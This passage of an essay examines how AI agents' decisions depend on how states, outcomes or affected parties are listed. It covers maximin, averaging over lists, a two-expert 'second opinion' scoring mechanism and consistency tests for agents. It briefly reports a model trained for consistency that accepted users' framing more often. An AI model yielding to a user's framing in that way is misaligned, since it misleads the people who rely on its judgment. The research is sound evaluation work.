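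But almost anything can make a difference to some possible option. A bet on whether the city's reservoir holds an even number of fish divides "dry summer" into two states. Gustafsson expects such splits to make the number of states grow very large, and he leaves the problem open. If the divisions never end, as with bets on ever finer measurements of rainfall, the Laplace rule has no final list of states to count. The agent would need a measure of the size of each range of rainfall, and Norton's example of water and wine shows that different measures can give different probabilities.

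Fixing the list works better for parties, because the division can stop at individual people. Each resident has a claim to water, and no part of a resident has a separate claim. Maximin therefore has one correct list to use, the list of residents. But the city has only neighbourhood averages, which don't show which plan would give its worst-served resident more water.

### Act only when the lists agree

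An agent can instead act only when its decision rule selects the same option on every reasonable list, and otherwise ask a person. An agent that uses the total over residents could go ahead with plan B, because that rule selects B on every list. An agent that uses maximin would have to ask, because the North–South list gives a different result from the other three. So would an agent that uses the sum with one weight per party, which selects B for North and South but A for the three neighbourhoods.

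The present service continues while the agent stays silent, so anyone who benefits from it has a reason to propose another list. The agent also needs to know which lists are reasonable. The North–South list leaves out the poor service that South-west would get under plan A, which the agent already knows about. If the agent drops every list that leaves out relevant information the agent has, only the neighbourhood list remains, and maximin selects B. That seems right here, but it amounts to fixing one list. Requiring agreement is more useful when neither list contains the other, for example if the city has figures by neighbourhood and figures by age group but none for age groups within neighbourhoods.

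An agent that takes "no verdict" as permission to choose either plan can also do harm. Suppose a plan A+ gives every resident 0.2 more than plan A, and the lists disagree about how B compares with each of them. The agent could replace A+ with B and later replace B with A, leaving everyone worse off than at the start. Asking a person prevents this if the agent remembers the answer. Asking about the list itself, such as whether 50 people with poor service should count as a party of their own, also helps because the answer will apply to later decisions.

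### Average over lists

Averaging always produces a verdict. Sinn averaged probabilities, and the water agent can average worst figures. If it gives equal weight to the North–South list and the neighbourhood list, plan A scores (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and plan B scores 5. If the North–South list has weight *w*, plan A scores 2 + 4*w* and plan B still scores 5, so plan A wins when *w* is above 0.75.

Suppose the city's school, police and voting districts all follow the North–South boundary. Four lists now divide the city into North and South and one splits South further, so equal weights give plan A an average of 5.2 and plan B an average of 5. Plan A wins because the average counts the same division four times. The agent could merge the four lists into one, but it would then need a rule for deciding which lists are duplicates, just as it originally needed a rule for deciding which groups count as separate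 parties.

Averaging also requires a common scale. With one weight per party, plan A's sums on the two lists are 12 and 18, and plan B's are 12.5 and 17.5, so both plans average 15. If the agent first divides each sum by the number of parties on that list, A averages 6 and B about 6.04, so the agent chooses B.

Averaging can make answers consistent without making them more accurate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tested simulated agents that state how likely a claim is to be true or to be false. Suppose an agent gives "true" a probability of 70% but, when asked separately, gives "false" 50%. The second answer implies a 50% probability for "true". Averaging this with the first answer gives 60% for "true" and 40% for "false", which add up to 100%. But if the claim is true, the first answer alone would have been more accurate. The study found that this kind of correction can reduce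 the average error over the two wordings and still have a larger error than the better wording alone.

### Refine until the choice is settled

None of these strategies indicates how much detail is enough. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, want an expert, which could be an AI system, to supply the list of outcomes that matters to a particular decision. Their model has a decision-maker who chooses an action from the probabilities of the listed outcomes, a score *S* between 0 and 1 that is higher for simpler lists, and a margin δ that says how large a change in the decision counts. They look for either of two lists:

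- the simplest list that no further split could use to change the decision by δ or more, which we can call the simplest *settled* list;
- the simplest list that leads to the same decision as full information, to within δ.

In one example, a company can keep its old software or deploy a new version. It values the outcomes "exceeds target", "meets target", "minor failure" and "major failure" at 10, 9, 5 and 0. In the same order, their probabilities are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% for the old software and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% for the new. When outcomes are merged into a group, the company doesn't know the probabilities within it, so it treats them as equally likely.

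| List of outcomes | Old software | New software | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | **7.6** | 7.45 | Keep the old |
| "Exceeds" and "meets" merged | **7.9** | 7.38 | Keep the old |
| "Exceeds" and "meets" merged, both failures merged | 7.4 | **7.75** | Deploy the new |
| All four merged | 6 | 6 | Keep the old, by default |

Three outcomes are enough for a settled list. The last row also leads to the right choice, but only because the company keeps the old software in a tie, and a finer list could change that choice.

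No scoring system can reliably get a single expert to report either kind of list for every decision-maker. Sometimes a report of one undivided outcome is enough, and then it must earn the highest score. But the company never sees what the report leaves out, so the expert can earn the same score with the same report when the missing detail would have changed the decision.

Two experts can solve this problem by checking each other. In the *second opinion mechanism*, the first reports a list and the second may split it further. The first expert's score is

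2 × *S*(first list) − *S*(second list), minus 4 if the split changes the decision by δ or more.

The second expert's score is the negative of the first expert's. If a split can change the decision, the second expert gains by making that split, and the first expert's score falls below zero. If no split can change the decision, the second expert does best by repeating the first list, which leaves the first expert with a score of *S*(first list). The first expert therefore does best by reporting the simplest settled list.

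The same game applies to the parties in the water case. Suppose the decision-maker uses maximin, the most detailed figures available are for the three neighbourhoods, and a list of *n* parties has a simplicity of 1 − *n*/24.

| First expert's list | Choice | Can a further split change it? | First expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | B | Yes, by separating North and South | −3.00 |
| North; South | A | Yes, by dividing South | −3.04 |
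| South-west; everyone else | B | No | **0.92** |
| North; South-west; South-east | B | No | 0.88 |

The best list separates out the neighbourhood that plan A would serve badly. But the list "South-east; everyone else" gets the same score, even though it groups the badly served residents with people in North. The mechanism rewards a list for settling the choice, even if the list doesn't show the reason for that choice.

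Hudson and colleagues add a *rebuttal* to get the simplest list that leads to the full-information decision. The first expert may split the list once more and avoids the penalty if this restores the original decision. In this example, the first expert could report the whole city as one party. If the second expert separated North from South, the first could divide South and bring back plan B. This gives the right choice with the least information, but the decision-maker learns nothing about who is badly served.

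The city can also use the idea of a settled list to decide when to stop collecting data. South-west's average is 2 under plan A, so A's worst figure can't rise above 2 on any finer list. Once the city knows that everyone would receive more than 2 under plan B, no further survey can make maximin choose A, so the city doesn't need to find out exactly what each household would receive.

When the set of outcomes is very large, Hudson and colleagues assume that the decision eventually stops changing as the list becomes finer. The sum with one weight per party can violate this assumption. Dividing South favours plan A and dividing North favours plan B, so someone could reverse the choice repeatedly by dividing the two districts in turn. People's choices can be just as unstable. The household that bought insurance only when the list separated flood damage from other damage would let the second expert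 earn a reward without telling it anything new.

The researchers tested the mechanism on images of handwritten digits. A model chose which pixels to reveal, and a second network had to identify the digit from them. After training, the model revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the network identified 98.6% of the digits. But this high accuracy did not guarantee a stable decision. When the researchers added up to 32 more pixels, chosen to change the network's decision as much as possible, only 40.7% of the selections proved stable and matched the decision on the full image. Training with a smaller margin and a penalty based on the worst of eight follow-up moves raised this to 90.6%, but the model then revealed 71.5 pixels on average instead of 31.4.

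In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote software tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 choose the better of two faulty programs without seeing their code. When simply asked for tests, Opus wrote nearly 14 per pair. Strong demands for brevity reduced this to just under 2 but made the tests less helpful. Prompts that explained the mechanism did better overall. With one of them, Opus wrote an average of 2.5 tests and Sonnet chose correctly 86% of the time. Training on the mechanism's scores also reduced the number of tests for six of eight open models, with a significant loss of accuracy in only one.

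### A test for agents

A designer can check an agent by rewriting one decision in several ways and counting how often its choice changes. For a water agent told to use maximin over the listed parties, the versions could look like this:

| Version | Change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | None | Same plan |
| Duplicated parties | South becomes two neighbourhoods, both at 6 under plan A and 5 under plan B | Same plan |
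| Merged outcomes | Two equally bad pump failures, at 4% and 6%, become one at 10% | Same plan |
| Different steps | Twelve months of steady service become four quarters | Same plan |
| Added information | South becomes two neighbourhoods, at 2 and 10 under plan A and both at 5 under plan B | Switch from A to B |

The repeat measures how often the agent's choice changes by chance. Changes above that rate in the next three versions are faults. Changes in the last version need a separate count, because an agent that ignored all new information would look perfectly consistent. That version has the same number of parties as the duplicated version, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new information.

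Ahmmed and Tuhin come closest to this design. They took 100 four-option questions and either added paraphrases of a wrong option or replaced it with distinct subcategories. Adding five paraphrases changed Laya's choice on 40% of the questions. Replacing a wrong option with six subcategories cut Laya's accuracy from 88% to 77%, so distinct parts can also draw a model away from the right answer. Subcategories are closer than paraphrases to Fox and Clemen's salary ranges. However, 100 questions are enough to detect only large effects. For example, the 95% interval for Laya's accuracy with five paraphrases runs from 46% to 66%.

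Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of dividing time, in *Same Facts, Different Updates*. They asked four models which of two patients should get priority for treatment. Treatment was slightly less likely to succeed for patient B (82.5%) than for patient A (85%). The researchers added a social detail, such as patient B's lower-income background, either later in the same conversation or in a fresh session containing all the facts. The detail's effect differed significantly between the two set-ups in 16 of 32 combinations of model and detail. In 11 of those 16, the model moved further towards patient B when the conversation included its earlier answer. This shows that dividing a decision into turns can matter, but the earlier answer is itself extra text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

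In a related result, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts for the first day were more coherent when the prompt asked the model to consider the next three days instead of the next two. Some irrelevant remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. A remark that the user's "gut" put the probability at around 70% had one of the largest effects. Rewritten versions should therefore differ only in the list.

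It is easy to change a case's meaning by accident when rewording it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote in which people who choose option B die if too few others choose it. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the description stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The researchers call the descriptions logically equivalent, but the second doesn't specify what happens if exactly half choose B. This omission seems too small to explain such a large difference, but a careful test would specify that outcome.

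*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of three language models, in which 18% of the results violated the expected relation between the original and the rewritten version. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11%.

Two other studies suggest ways to reduce such errors. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions, including an unchanged repeat and a control that deliberately added a misleading contrast. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave effectively unchanged responses 79.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the larger Hermes-4-70B. But the study measured how closely the text resembled a reference solution, and two similar texts can recommend different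 actions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing results. It treats two descriptions of a task as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as the same booked meeting, whatever steps the agent takes. A test of the water agent could likewise compare which valves end up closed.

None of these tests changes the list of affected parties or the length of a planning step, so those changes still need to be tried.

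A good score would not show that the agent's choices are right, because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with an informed judge's answers. Training for consistency can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral arguments gave consistent answers when the order of presentation changed, but it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Putting four selected examples in the prompt instead of training the model also made its answers consistent, but raised that figure to 29%.
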